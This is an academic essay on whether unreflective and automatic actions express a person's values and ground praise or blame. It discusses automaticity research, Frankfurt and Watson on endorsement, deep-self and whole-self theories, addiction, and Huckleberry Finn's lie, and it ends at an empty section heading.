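# Whether unreflective and automatic actions express the agent's own values

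## What it means for an action to express someone's values

People do many things without first thinking about them, such as greeting a colleague, interrupting, flinching, taking their usual route, forgetting a promise, or noticing one guest's discomfort and missing another's. Others regularly judge them by this behavior, and often trust it more than their considered statements. Moral psychologists and philosophers of action ask whether such conduct can show what a person values, and whether others may praise or blame the person for it. One reason for doubt is that an act the person did not choose, or did not even know of, may belong to them only in the way a sneeze does.

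Two passengers are on a crowded subway train. One loses his footing and steps on a stranger's toe. The other shoves through the crowd towards his favourite seat and steps on a stranger's toe on the way. Neither man intended to step on anyone, and both may be unaware that they did. The second man may even have been trying to avoid people's feet. Still, a witness would think the first man clumsy at worst, but the second selfish.

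The witness takes the shove to express an attitude, which requires more than being caused by one. Suppose a woman's love of opera keeps her out late, and the next day she yawns through a friend's story. Her love of opera helped cause the yawn, but the yawn does not show that she loves opera. An action expresses an attitude when someone who understood the action would learn from it that the agent has that attitude. The shove seems to show that other people's comfort counts for little with this man when he wants a seat, but it is puzzling how an act he did not intend can show this.

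### What "automatic" covers

Habitual actions are common, and many are also intended. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia to report what they were doing six times a day for a week. By the participants' own account, habit triggered 65% of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88%, while 76% matched their intentions. At least four in ten of the behaviours were therefore both triggered by habit and in line with an intention. Self-report is unreliable here because people may not know what prompted their actions, but the overlap suggests that we shouldn't assume habitual actions are unintended.

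The word "automatic" makes that mistake easy because it covers several features. Bargh's *The four horsemen of automaticity* (1994) lists four in its full title: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. Moors's *Automaticity* (2015) gives usable definitions of them. A person controls a process when she has a goal about it and the goal is achieved because she had it. If her goal was to do the thing, she did it intentionally. If her goal was to prevent or interrupt it, she had the power to stop it. A process is unconscious when she is unaware of what triggers it, what it produces, or what happens in between. It is efficient when it takes little attention.

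These features can occur separately, as when someone drives home along a familiar road. She keeps the car in its lane with small steering corrections that take little attention and that she is hardly aware of making. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) reports that drivers in still air kept their lane better when a second mental task distracted them, but that the same distraction made lane-keeping worse in gusts of wind. Lane-keeping is therefore efficient in some conditions and demanding in others, which fits Moors's view that these features belong to the conditions under which a process runs, not to the process itself. Although the driver is hardly aware of her corrections, they serve her intention to get home, and she has control over them because she can pull over whenever she likes. By contrast, when she blinks at an insect, she knows that she blinked but could not have prevented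 it.

A popular view nevertheless divides mental processes into those that are intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful, and those that are none of these. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, reject this view as unsupported by the evidence and internally incoherent. Pennycook (2018) replies in *The Insidious Number Two* that current dual-process theorists had already given up the assumptions under attack. So neither side defends the claim that the four features always go together. Moors advises specifying which features one has in mind whenever one calls a process automatic, and anyone who offers "it was automatic" as an excuse should do the same. The shover, for example, had no goal about the stranger's toe and no awareness of it, but he could have stopped shoving.

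### Wanting, judging good and caring

Someone's "values" can also mean what they want, what they judge good, or what they care about. Wanting is a pull towards something, and it may be brief. A man at a party may want a third drink while thinking it a bad idea and attaching no lasting importance to drink. To judge something good is to think it deserves support or pursuit. Someone may sincerely judge that contemporary dance is worth public money and feel nothing when the local company closes. Caring is a lasting attachment to a thing for its own sake, and it shows in motives, emotions, judgments and a reluctance to lose the attachment. A supporter may sincerely say that it does not matter which team wins and still be miserable whenever hers loses.

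Philosophers use the phrase "deep self" for the attitudes that settle what a person stands for, and they disagree about which attitudes those are. On endorsement theories, they are the motives she approves of on reflection. On care theories, they are her attachments, whether or not she approves of them. The disagreement matters only if what a person cares about can differ from what she judges worthwhile. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks it can. For example, the mother of a serial killer may judge her son a worthless human being but be unable to stop caring for him.

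Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, doubts the example of the mother's unshakeable concern for her son. A mother who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel this concern. Smith therefore thinks the mother's care responds to their shared history, which she treats, at some level, as a reason. Smith admits that she sees no rational way to settle the matter by trading cases. More importantly for automatic action, she adds that people can treat something as a reason without being fully aware of it, and against their own stated beliefs, as when someone with egalitarian convictions finds herself treating a stranger's race as a ground for distrust. If so, even a theory based on judgments can allow that an unreflective act expresses the agent. But the theory must then include judgments that the agent would deny making, and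 a critic may question whether those are still judgments.

### From what an act reveals to what others may do about it

Whether the shove reveals the man's selfishness is a separate question from whether anyone may blame him for it. Much of the dispute over automatic action comes from confusing the two.

The idea of quality of will links them. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) imagined someone treading on his hand. It may hurt as much if the person does it by accident while trying to help as if he does it in contempt, but the resentment differs because it responds to the attitude behind the injury. Strawson held that "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people's behaviour displays. Indifference matters most for unreflective conduct, because malice usually needs a target and some purpose,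 while a man can be indifferent to the people around him without thinking of them at all. The shover seems to be an example.

Strawson also explained that excuses such as "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" don't challenge the agent's standing as a responsible person. They show that he could have caused the injury while having all the regard for others that they could demand of him. Someone who says "He's only a child" is instead asking the injured party to drop that demand. The passenger who stumbled can expect people to accept an excuse of the first kind. The shover can truthfully say that he didn't know about the toe, but this does little to excuse him, because his not knowing is part of what he is blamed for.

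In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson argued that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. Attributability concerns whether an act reflects on the agent's character and opens it to appraisal. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes this as whether the act expresses who the agent is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability concerns whether others may make demands of her and respond with blame or sanctions when she fails to meet them. Watson separated the two, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, because sanctions raise questions of fairness that appraisal does not. If a man's squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for others, his cruelty may be attributable to him even though it may be unfair to hold him accountable for it in the usual way.

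Shoemaker (2011) added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, the paper that Smith was answering. An agent is answerable when others can ask her for the reasons she takes to justify what she did. The witness who thinks the shover selfish is treating the shove as attributable to him. A passenger who asks "Why couldn't you wait?" is treating him as answerable, and he could reply that he wanted the window, though that is probably a poor answer. The person whose toe he stepped on, who resents him and expects an apology, is holding him accountable. "Why did you step on my foot?" is a stranger question, because he had no reason for stepping on it. Whether he is answerable for the toe, or only for the shove, depends on whether his failure to look out for feet reflects a judgment about how much feet matter.

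The subway case involves attributability, answerability and accountability together, which might suggest that they are a single kind of responsibility. Smith suspects that they are, and that this kind is answerability. She discusses two of Shoemaker's examples about a married couple. In the first, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, missing her hints about what she would like, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, he has several affairs, and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker holds that George is only answerable for the first failure but accountable for the second. Smith replies that if Martha lost her temper over the carnations, George would have done nothing different, so his kind of responsibility would not have changed. The two stories differ in how seriously he has failed. She also objects that attributability covers too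 much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person treats others, yet a speaker who has called Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital will take it back on learning that Joe has the disorder.

The carnation argument succeeds against anyone who distinguishes kinds of responsibility by the injured party's reactions. It is weaker against the version in Shoemaker's 2015 book, which ties each kind to something about the agent. *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert's (2016) review of that book, reports that in Shoemaker's view attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgment and accountability concerns regard for others, and that the last two require capacities some people lack. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty even though he cannot weigh other people's interests as reasons or understand what they demand of him when they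 are angry.

Someone who acts on a whim may also show a lack of regard, and so be accountable, without revealing anything about his character. This matters for automatic action because a single act is often the only evidence available. If the shover is usually considerate, the stranger may be right to resent him and the witness wrong about his character.

### Control and knowledge

Two conditions on responsibility have wide support. The agent must have had control over what she did, which many take to mean that she could have done otherwise. She must also have known what she was doing, or at least she could and should have known. These conditions still apply when we attend to quality of will. De Mesel, in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, points out that Strawson came to count the ability to do otherwise as necessary for responsibility, and listed a knowledge condition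 alongside it.

Automatic action puts both conditions in doubt, because the agent may not have intended the act or been able to stop it easily, and she may not even have noticed it. The subway case is fairly easy for a defender of both conditions, who can say that the man's responsibility for stepping on the toe derives from his responsibility for the shove. He intended the shove and could have stopped it, and anyone who shoves through a packed carriage should expect to hurt somebody. But many unreflective acts and omissions do not result from an earlier act of this kind, or the agent could not have foreseen the result when she performed the earlier act.

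Attributionists hold that an agent is responsible for an act, in the full sense that includes blame, if it reflects her evaluative attitudes, whether or not she controlled it. Critics such as Levy reply that this reduces blame to little more than a low opinion of someone.

Some philosophers keep the control condition but change what it requires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that the process that actually produces an action must be the agent's own and must be responsive to reasons. It must detect reasons in an understandable pattern, though it may miss some, and in at least one possible case a good reason to act differently must lead it to produce a different action. Behaviour under hypnosis is not responsive in this way, because it would have been the same whatever reasons there were.

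That test does not require prior deliberation, so an automatic process might pass, depending largely on what counts as part of the process. The driver's steering routine alone registers little besides the edge of the lane, and Fischer and Ravizza require a process that can register moral considerations too. If the process also includes her readiness to brake for a child in the road, it looks far more responsive. The theory gives no obvious rule for choosing between these descriptions.

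Psychologists test for habit by removing the value of an outcome and checking whether people keep producing the response that used to earn it. This is a narrow test of whether behaviour follows reasons. In *Two facets of automaticity*, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty compared performance on such tests with the speed and steady timing of people's movements. Across five datasets and 1,065 participants, those who moved most fluently were less likely to persist out of habit. The responses were simple laboratory ones, and a correlation across people cannot show whether a particular practised act was still open to reasons. Still, the result modestly weakens the inference from "she did it without effort" to "she could not have done otherwise".

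## An addict who hates his addiction and the test of endorsement

A man hates his addiction to a drug. He has tried everything he can think of to stop, but the craving is always too strong. Nobody makes him take the drug, and when he takes it he wants nothing more strongly. Still, he would probably say he takes it against his will. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this "unwilling addict" in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982).

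If people showed their values whenever they acted on their strongest desire, this man would value the drug above everything else, which is hard to believe of someone so desperate to be rid of it. Endorsement theorists think the craving doesn't express his values because he doesn't approve of it. Frankfurt and Watson can both say more about automatic actions than one might expect from a view that requires approval, given that people do such things without stopping to approve of anything.

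### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's squash player

Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. He calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act the person's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to give in to it. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict sides with one desire against the other, which is why he can sensibly describe the craving as a force other than his own. An action passes Frankfurt's test if the agent wants to be moved by the desire behind it.

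A willing addict would pass the test of endorsement. His craving is just as irresistible, but he is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, although he could not have stopped himself. He still lacks free will because, as T. M. Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. According to Scanlon, the unwilling addict lacks both free will and responsibility. Frankfurt also imagines a "wanton" addict, who may be clever about getting the drug but never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Animals and small children are also wantons.

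Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes wanting something from thinking it good. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to do this even though he sees no value in hurting the man, not even a small value outweighed by good manners.

Watson therefore distinguishes two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, lead him to judge what to do, all things considered. His motivational system is whatever moves him to act. He acts freely when the considerations that determine his judgment also determine what he does. A kleptomaniac is unfree because his desire to steal operates more or less independently of his judgments. The unwilling addict presumably also fails Watson's test, since he thinks he ought not to take the drug.

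The two tests often give the same result, but Frankfurt's agent asks which of his desires he wants to act on, while Watson's asks which of his possible actions is most worth doing. Watson thinks that people usually deliberate in the second way, and that someone who has decided what is worth doing will then want to act on the corresponding desire.

### Interrupting without thinking

A man interrupts a junior colleague in a meeting. He did not decide to do it and hardly notices it. Does the interruption express anything he values?

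Neither test requires him to have reflected at the time. Frankfurt says that the conformity of a person's will to his second-order volitions may be "thoughtless and spontaneous". Some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or effort, and others are nasty, also without forethought. Frankfurt also allows that someone can have a desire, including a desire about his desires, without knowing it. So a second-order volition can be a standing preference that the person seldom or never thinks about.

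If the interrupter likes being the quickest person in the room and is happy for his impatience to drive him, the interruption is his own on Frankfurt's test. If he has often resolved to let people finish and is exasperated with himself afterwards, his impatience is more like the unwilling addict's craving. But many people who interrupt probably have no preference, even a hidden one, about whether impatience should move them. Frankfurt accepts that adults sometimes act wantonly in this way, and says that a wanton neither wants the will he has nor wants to be without it. His test therefore leaves open whether many unreflective acts express the agent. Yet the colleague who was interrupted may well think that the man puts little value on what she has to say, and the fact that he had never formed a view about his impatience would be a strange defence.

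Watson's test covers more cases, because people have values that bear on situations they have never deliberated about. He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that the person would describe, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good life. If the interrupter would say in such a moment that everyone deserves a hearing, the interruption goes against his values even though he did not think about them.

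The addict's professing a value is not enough to show that he holds it. Watson adds that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, this would count against his having it. If a man praises listening but never listens, we have reason to doubt that he values it. Even on a theory based on judgment, then, a long record of automatic conduct is evidence of what someone values, though interrupting someone once is weak evidence.

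Habits raise a further difficulty because many of them come from training. Watson describes someone who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, and someone who cannot bear the idea of divorce though he sees no reason to stay married. Both may feel this way only because of their upbringing. Watson thinks such feelings are no more part of a person's values than hunger is, even when the person expresses them in moral language. The same could be true of automatic courtesy, or of automatic deference to superiors. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the person would endorse it.

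### Why should a desire about a desire count for more?

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order desires are still desires. If the wanton addict can be indifferent to whether his craving or his aversion wins, somebody else could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins. Adding such desires to the conflict, Watson writes, "is just to increase the number of contenders". Adding a third-order desire to support a second-order one doesn't help, since the same doubt arises about that. Teaching notes from MIT give an example from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett of someone who wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. This wish does not seem to have any special claim to represent the person.

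Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that no question remains about whether he wants to want this. Watson objects that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. If commitment is what matters, then it makes the desire the man's own whatever the orders of desire, and he might as well commit himself directly to a course of action. This seems right. It also makes it harder to count automatic conduct as the agent's own, because committing oneself decisively sounds like something one has to do, and the interrupter has not done it.

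Frankfurt later revised his answer. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters lists the ideas Frankfurt added, including wholeheartedness and satisfaction, and questions how far they succeed. Satisfaction, which Frankfurt introduced in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), is the most useful for unreflective acts. A person is satisfied with a desire when he has no interest in changing it. This is the absence of an attitude, so it needs no higher attitude to support it, and the regress stops. Someone could be satisfied in this way with hundreds of motives he has never stopped to approve.

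A person might also have no interest in changing because he is exhausted or depressed. Frankfurt tried to rule out such empty satisfaction by requiring that it come from the person's appreciation of his own psychological condition. But this again excludes the interrupter if he has never noticed his impatience. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, James Stacey Taylor blames the whole approach of explaining identification by a person's attitudes towards his own desires. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) himself put love beside reason as something that determines how people are moved, and a person can love something without approving of that love.

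Michael Bratman proposed another solution, which gives policies the role that Frankfurt gave to second-order volitions. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the fact that people reflect on their motives, make plans, and think of themselves as lasting through time. They can therefore adopt "self-governing policies" about how much weight to give a desire when deciding what to do. A parent might have a policy of never treating her own anger as a reason to punish a child. Bratman thinks this policy has authority because it ties together what she thinks and does over the years, not because it ranks above her anger. Muckle (2023), in *Self-Governing Policies*, explains that Bratman combines this with a view of personal identity descended from Locke's, on which such connections help make someone the same person over time.

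Bratman's appeal to policies works well for some habits. A teacher who decided years ago to let pupils finish their sentences may now wait for them without thinking, and her waiting expresses that policy. The appeal to policies is less helpful for understanding the interrupter, who probably has no policy about impatience. But Bratman was trying to explain what it is to identify with a motive and to govern oneself, and in his main early paper on identification he explicitly set responsibility aside. The interrupter is not governing himself very well, but his interruption may still show what he thinks of his colleague.

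### Approval in some degree

The test could require only that the interrupter would have approved if asked, even if he never actually approved of anything, which is attractive except that asking can change the answer. Facing an angry colleague, he may sincerely disown a motive he was content with five minutes before, or invent a justification that had nothing to do with why he spoke.

Gorman, in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, gives a more careful version that requires much less approval. The agent need only be disposed to find something appealing about acting on her motive if she reflected on it at the time, with her other mental states unchanged. She need not think the action good or justified overall, or be aware of liking anything about it. Gorman argues that the rival deep-self theories all guarantee at least this much approval, whether they appeal to endorsement, values, plans or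 cares.

The interrupter could easily meet this standard while disapproving of his interruption overall, because he likes getting his point in first. Gorman thinks a deep-self theory should give this result. Early versions did not distinguish weakness from compulsion, so anyone who gave in to temptation seemed to have an excuse. Unlike the interrupter, a person with tics may find nothing to like in the urge that produces them. Gorman quotes the writer Josh Hanagarne, who has Tourette's syndrome and thought of it as a parasite, which he named Misty. Gorman suggests that the urge to tic is more like part of the agent's surroundings than part of the agent. If someone offers to give $100 to famine relief provided you don't scratch an itchy elbow, the itch is a circumstance you have to deal with, much as a staircase would be.

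Some philosophers distrust the claim that a desire one acts on is not one's own. Terence Penelhum called it "moral trickery". Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suspect that people who admire self-control experience their own weakness as foreign to them because they don't want to admit that they chose badly. Gorman replies that everyone accepts that a twitch isn't really the person's doing, even though people could abuse that excuse too. Gorman adds that critics may be generalising from their own milder urges. Both sides can be right about different people. A report of alienation is more credible when the behaviour gives the person nothing she wants.

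Someone might be glad to have the motivation that keeps him breathing, but this does not make him responsible for breathing. So Gorman requires that the action happen in a way suitably connected to the person's liking for the motive, and not merely coincide with it. Gorman also claims only that some degree of approval is necessary, and leaves the full account to a separate 2019 paper. This restriction matters because even Frankfurt's unwilling addict may like something about the drug. If slight liking were sufficient, the craving would count as his own.

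### The man with a puritan upbringing

The discussion so far has relied on the interrupter's considered judgments as a fixed standard. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, doubts that they can be one, because some of a person's considered judgments may not represent him either. He calls this the "Which Judgments?" problem.

Watson mentions a man with a puritan upbringing who feels inhibited about sex but judges that sexual pleasure is worthwhile. Watson can easily explain this case, because the judgment belongs to the man's values and the inhibition is left over from his childhood. Sripada changes the story so that the man judges bodily pleasure to be forbidden, even when he is perfectly calm. Sripada thinks that this judgment too reflects the man's upbringing rather than the man himself. Calm reflection will not remove it, and he remarks that a bout of lust might do more to show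 the man what he values. Requiring that the man not deceive himself does not help if this only means that the judgment must really be his, since that is the question to be settled. A theorist could add stricter conditions, such as full information and no errors of reasoning, but Sripada expects any such list to have counterexamples.

A defender of Watson can reply that many people hold values their parents taught them, and we don't usually deny that those values are their own, so we should accept that this man values chastity, however sad that may be. Whether this reply succeeds depends on facts that the example leaves out. Sripada supposes that the man has none of the lasting emotions and motives that would go with caring about sexual propriety, and that he may really care about pleasing his family and his church. In that case, his judgment plausibly misrepresents him, which is part of why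 Sripada replaces judgments with cares. But this isn't plausible at all if the man also grieves over his lapses for their own sake and would hate to lose his convictions.

The problem affects automatic actions. Suppose Watson's man and Sripada's man both look away from a nude painting before they have time to think. On Watson's test, looking away conflicts with the first man's values and agrees with the second man's. On Sripada's view, it might express neither man's attitude to sex.

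Teaching notes from Pomona College ask students to think of someone who would be freer if he acted on a desire he wishes he did not have. Arpaly's example of Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and wishes she were not, may be such a case. Lynn's favourite college professor would probably tell her to accept who she is, but Arpaly says that reading moral psychology would lead her to conclude that her desires for women were not truly her own. Gorman answers that a desire can be an authentic part of Lynn without having the authority to speak for her in the sense that matters for responsibility. That reply protects the theory of responsibility but partly concedes the point about values, since it would be unwise to judge what Lynn cares about only by what she approves of. Arpaly's best-known counterexample, Huckleberry Finn, does the right thing against his own judgment, and many readers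 think better of him for it.

### JoJo and the origins of a self

Another worry is that someone may meet every test of endorsement and still owe his values to other people. In 1987 the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, admires him, and comes to rule as he did, sending people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody coerces him. He wants to be moved by the desires that move him, and his reflective judgments support them. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because with such an upbringing he could hardly have come to see that what he does is wrong. She adds that a responsible person must be sane, meaning able to know what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

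Watson had already raised part of this difficulty in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have effective second-order volitions. He thinks that indoctrination needs to be treated differently from compulsion, and he admits in a footnote that the objection also applies to his own theory.

Watson gave a fuller reply to Wolf in 1996, in the essay that separated attributability from accountability. He argued that someone who acts on his own values shows what he stands for, and that judging him cruel or cowardly on that basis is a serious appraisal of him as an agent. JoJo's childhood bears on the separate question of whether it is fair to make demands of him and punish him.

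Watson's reply seems correct about expression. If JoJo slaps a servant without thinking, the slap shows his contempt for servants as plainly as a written order would, and learning about his father explains the contempt without making it any less his. The reply is weaker when the value is new. If a hypnotist implanted a second-order desire in someone last night, an example the MIT notes suggest, few people would say the person stands for it this morning. JoJo, by contrast, has lived by his values for years, and they have shaped his friendships, his plans and what he finds funny. How far a value has become part of someone's life probably matters more than whether they chose it, which is another reason not to make approval the whole test.

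### Can addicts resist?

Much of the evidence suggests that addicts can resist their cravings, although Frankfurt wrote as though a craving could be literally irresistible. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that addicts generally keep a good deal of control, and that they often use drugs for a purpose, such as relief from misery. Many people give up without treatment, often when a job or a child gives them a reason to. In some treatment programmes, staff reward patients for drug-free urine samples with vouchers or small sums of money, and the patients use less. This would be hard to explain if no addict could respond to a reason against taking the drug.

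Sripada accepts that addicts can usually resist a given craving, but denies that this means they have normal control. Self-control sometimes fails, and an addict has to exercise it again and again. Suppose an addict has ten cravings a day and resists each with a probability of 99%. If the outcomes are independent, his chance of going 30 days without a lapse is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. He could truthfully say he can't stay off the drug, although he was very likely to resist each craving.

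Part of Frankfurt's case survives this evidence. When the addict lapses, his strongest desire may still be one that he rejects and that is poor evidence of what he values, even if he could have resisted it. But the evidence weakens the inference that he has an excuse because he rejects the desire. If the unwilling addict seems blameless, this is probably because we imagine that he could not have done anything else, and not only because he disapproves of his craving. The interrupter who hates his habit disapproves of it as sincerely as the addict does of his, but he could have waited for his colleague to finish, and she has good reason to be annoyed with him.

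## Huckleberry Finn's lie and good action against one's own judgment

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy of about thirteen, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. When Jim thinks they are close to a free state, he talks happily about buying his wife and children out of slavery, or having someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is horrified. He grew up in Missouri, where the law and the church both treat slaves as property, and his conscience troubles him because he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels relieved.

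As Huck paddles off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two armed men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries for a second or two to tell them the truth, but he can't get the words out, and he says "He's white." He then leads them to believe that the man is his father and has smallpox, which keeps them away. Back on the raft he feels wretched, sure that he has done wrong by lacking the courage to turn Jim in.

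Huck knows that he is lying, and he does it skilfully, so the lie is not entirely automatic. But he did not reason his way to it, and minutes earlier he had resolved to do the opposite. Most readers think the lie shows something good about him, but an endorsement theorist would have to treat his reluctance to betray Jim much like the unwilling addict's craving.

### Sympathy against conscience

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Bennett uses "sympathy" for any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness, and insists that it is a feeling and not a judgment about what one ought to do. He points out that all the reasons Huck considers favour turning Jim in. Huck reasons that Miss Watson has done him no harm and that Jim's children belong to a man he doesn't even know. Against turning Jim in,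 Huck reports only that Jim's words took "the tuck" out of him and that he felt sick.

Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over, however strongly she feels its fright. He advises us to revise our principles when our sympathies show us what those principles lead to, and to rely on them when we are too tired or angry to feel much sympathy. Huck can't revise his principles because he cannot imagine any morality except the one he was taught. He decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest.

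Holton objects in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that if nothing but a feeling moved Huck, it is hard to see why readers admire him. Some people can't bear the sight of blood, and a boy might similarly be unable to bear the sight of a man in chains. That would be lucky for Jim, but it would reveal little about what the boy values.

Holton also disputes Bennett's real-life example of sympathy in conflict with bad morality, the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler. Bennett takes a speech in which Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" amid mass murder as evidence that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it. Holton replies that earlier in the same speech Himmler restricted decency to people of his own blood, and that nothing suggests he felt sympathy for anyone else. So Himmler's case does not show that someone can keep his sympathies fully separate from his moral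 beliefs, as Bennett supposes Huck does.

### The whole-self theory

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's lie a case of "inverse akrasia". Someone acts akratically when she does something other than what she believes is right, all things considered. Philosophers usually discuss cases where the act is worse than the one the agent judged right, but in inverse akrasia it is better. Arpaly and Schroeder think that Huck deserves praise for his lie, and that theories which identify the self with reason or with higher-order desires cannot explain why.

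On their own theory, the praise or blame a person deserves for an act depends on how well the attitudes behind it are integrated into her whole personality. An attitude is well integrated to the extent that it is deep and unopposed by other deep attitudes. Reason has no special authority, and a considered judgment may be shallower than an affection or an appetite. Because integration comes in degrees, the theory does not have to divide a person's motives into those that are truly hers and those that are alien to her.

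To apply this to Huck, we need to know how deep his concern for Jim is and what opposes it. It seems fairly deep, since it stopped him while he was trying hard to overcome it. His belief that helping a slave escape is theft opposes it, and if that belief is also deep, he deserves less praise. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly argues that his racist attitudes are shallow. Huck did not need to be tired or drunk for his concern for Jim to outweigh them.

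The fact that one attitude prevails over another isn't enough to show that it is deeper. If the prevailing attitude always counted as the deeper one, the theory would imply that nobody ever acts on a shallow attitude. We need evidence from other occasions. Arpaly mentions that Huck, to his own surprise, has already apologised to Jim, which is hard to reconcile with regarding Jim as less than human.

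The theory can also explain ordinary weakness of will. In an example from Arpaly, Mary knows that if she doesn't return a friend's book promptly, she will break a promise and cause needless distress. But it is freezing outside and she wants to work on her novel, so she keeps the book and feels guilty. Her love of comfort and her ambition may be among her deeper attitudes. Her concern for her promises conflicts with them, and it is deep enough to make her feel guilty and keep her from worse breaches of trust, but not to make her return the book. The theory therefore implies that she deserves some blame, but less than someone who doesn't care about promises at all, which seems right.

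### Responding to what makes an act right

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and that they deserve more praise the deeper the concern that moved them. They do not have to think of those reasons as moral ones.

Trying to do what is right is not enough on this account. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing a fellow Jew is wrong but that killing people in general is not. He would like to kill Tamara, but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but his reason for sparing her has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. As Arpaly reads the novel, Huck's time with Jim, by contrast, has led him to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he has never put this into words. That perception makes him reluctant to betray Jim,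 and Jim's being a person is also what makes the betrayal wrong. Huck therefore responds to the right reason, even though he believes he is doing wrong.

A merely squeamish boy would not be responding to a reason. Arpaly compares such a reaction to the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. Someone who helps on a whim, by contrast, may have the right reason but hardly any concern. Arpaly describes a woman woken on a Sunday morning by a phone call from a charity. She thinks "Oh, why not?" and donates because her credit card is near the bed. She wants to do some good, as a devoted philanthropist does, but she might not have donated if she had needed to get up and find her card.

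A person who acts for the right reason against their own judgment may still deserve little praise. Joseph Goebbels's diaries record moments of compassion for victims of the Nazis. He regarded this compassion as weakness and easily overcame it. Arpaly imagines that Goebbels, tired one evening, gave in to it and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve very little credit, because his compassion was shallow and conflicted with his deep racism.

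A person can care deeply about something without feeling it strongly. A thirsty person may feel her desire for a drink more intensely than her concern for her friends, while caring far more about her friends. To judge depth, Arpaly suggests looking at a person's emotions, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her from acting. A new concern can also be deep. A teacher who used to be indifferent to his students may read a book that changes him, and a few months later be as devoted as a colleague who has not missed a class in 26 years. If so, JoJo's years of living by his father's values are evidence that those values are deep, but they don't make them deep. A single unreflective act can then express a deep concern, though an observer who has seen only that act will find it hard to tell.

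The philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks how many of the reasons that make an act right a person has to respond to in order to deserve praise for it. In Harman's (2007) *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, a reply to the book in which Arpaly developed her account, Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want and gives it to Annabelle to make her happy. Trudy does the same for the same reason, but she is so obsessed with Annabelle that she would have done it even if it hurt other people. Harman thinks that Olivia deserves praise and Trudy deserves none, so responding to one central reason can't be enough. But hardly anyone responds to everything that makes an act right, which includes all the harms it doesn't do and the promises it doesn't break. Huck doesn't either, since a full explanation of why his lie was right would include considerations against it, such as the law, and why the harm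 to Jim outweighs them.

One approach is to ask what would have stopped Olivia and Trudy. Olivia would presumably have kept the cookie if giving it away had hurt someone, even though the possibility never occurred to her, while Trudy would not. This test resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an action be responsive to reasons. It leaves open how responsive Huck would have to be. But if he would lie to save Jim from slavery and would refuse to help Jim rob a stranger at gunpoint, he seems responsive enough to earn some praise.

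### The boy in the novel

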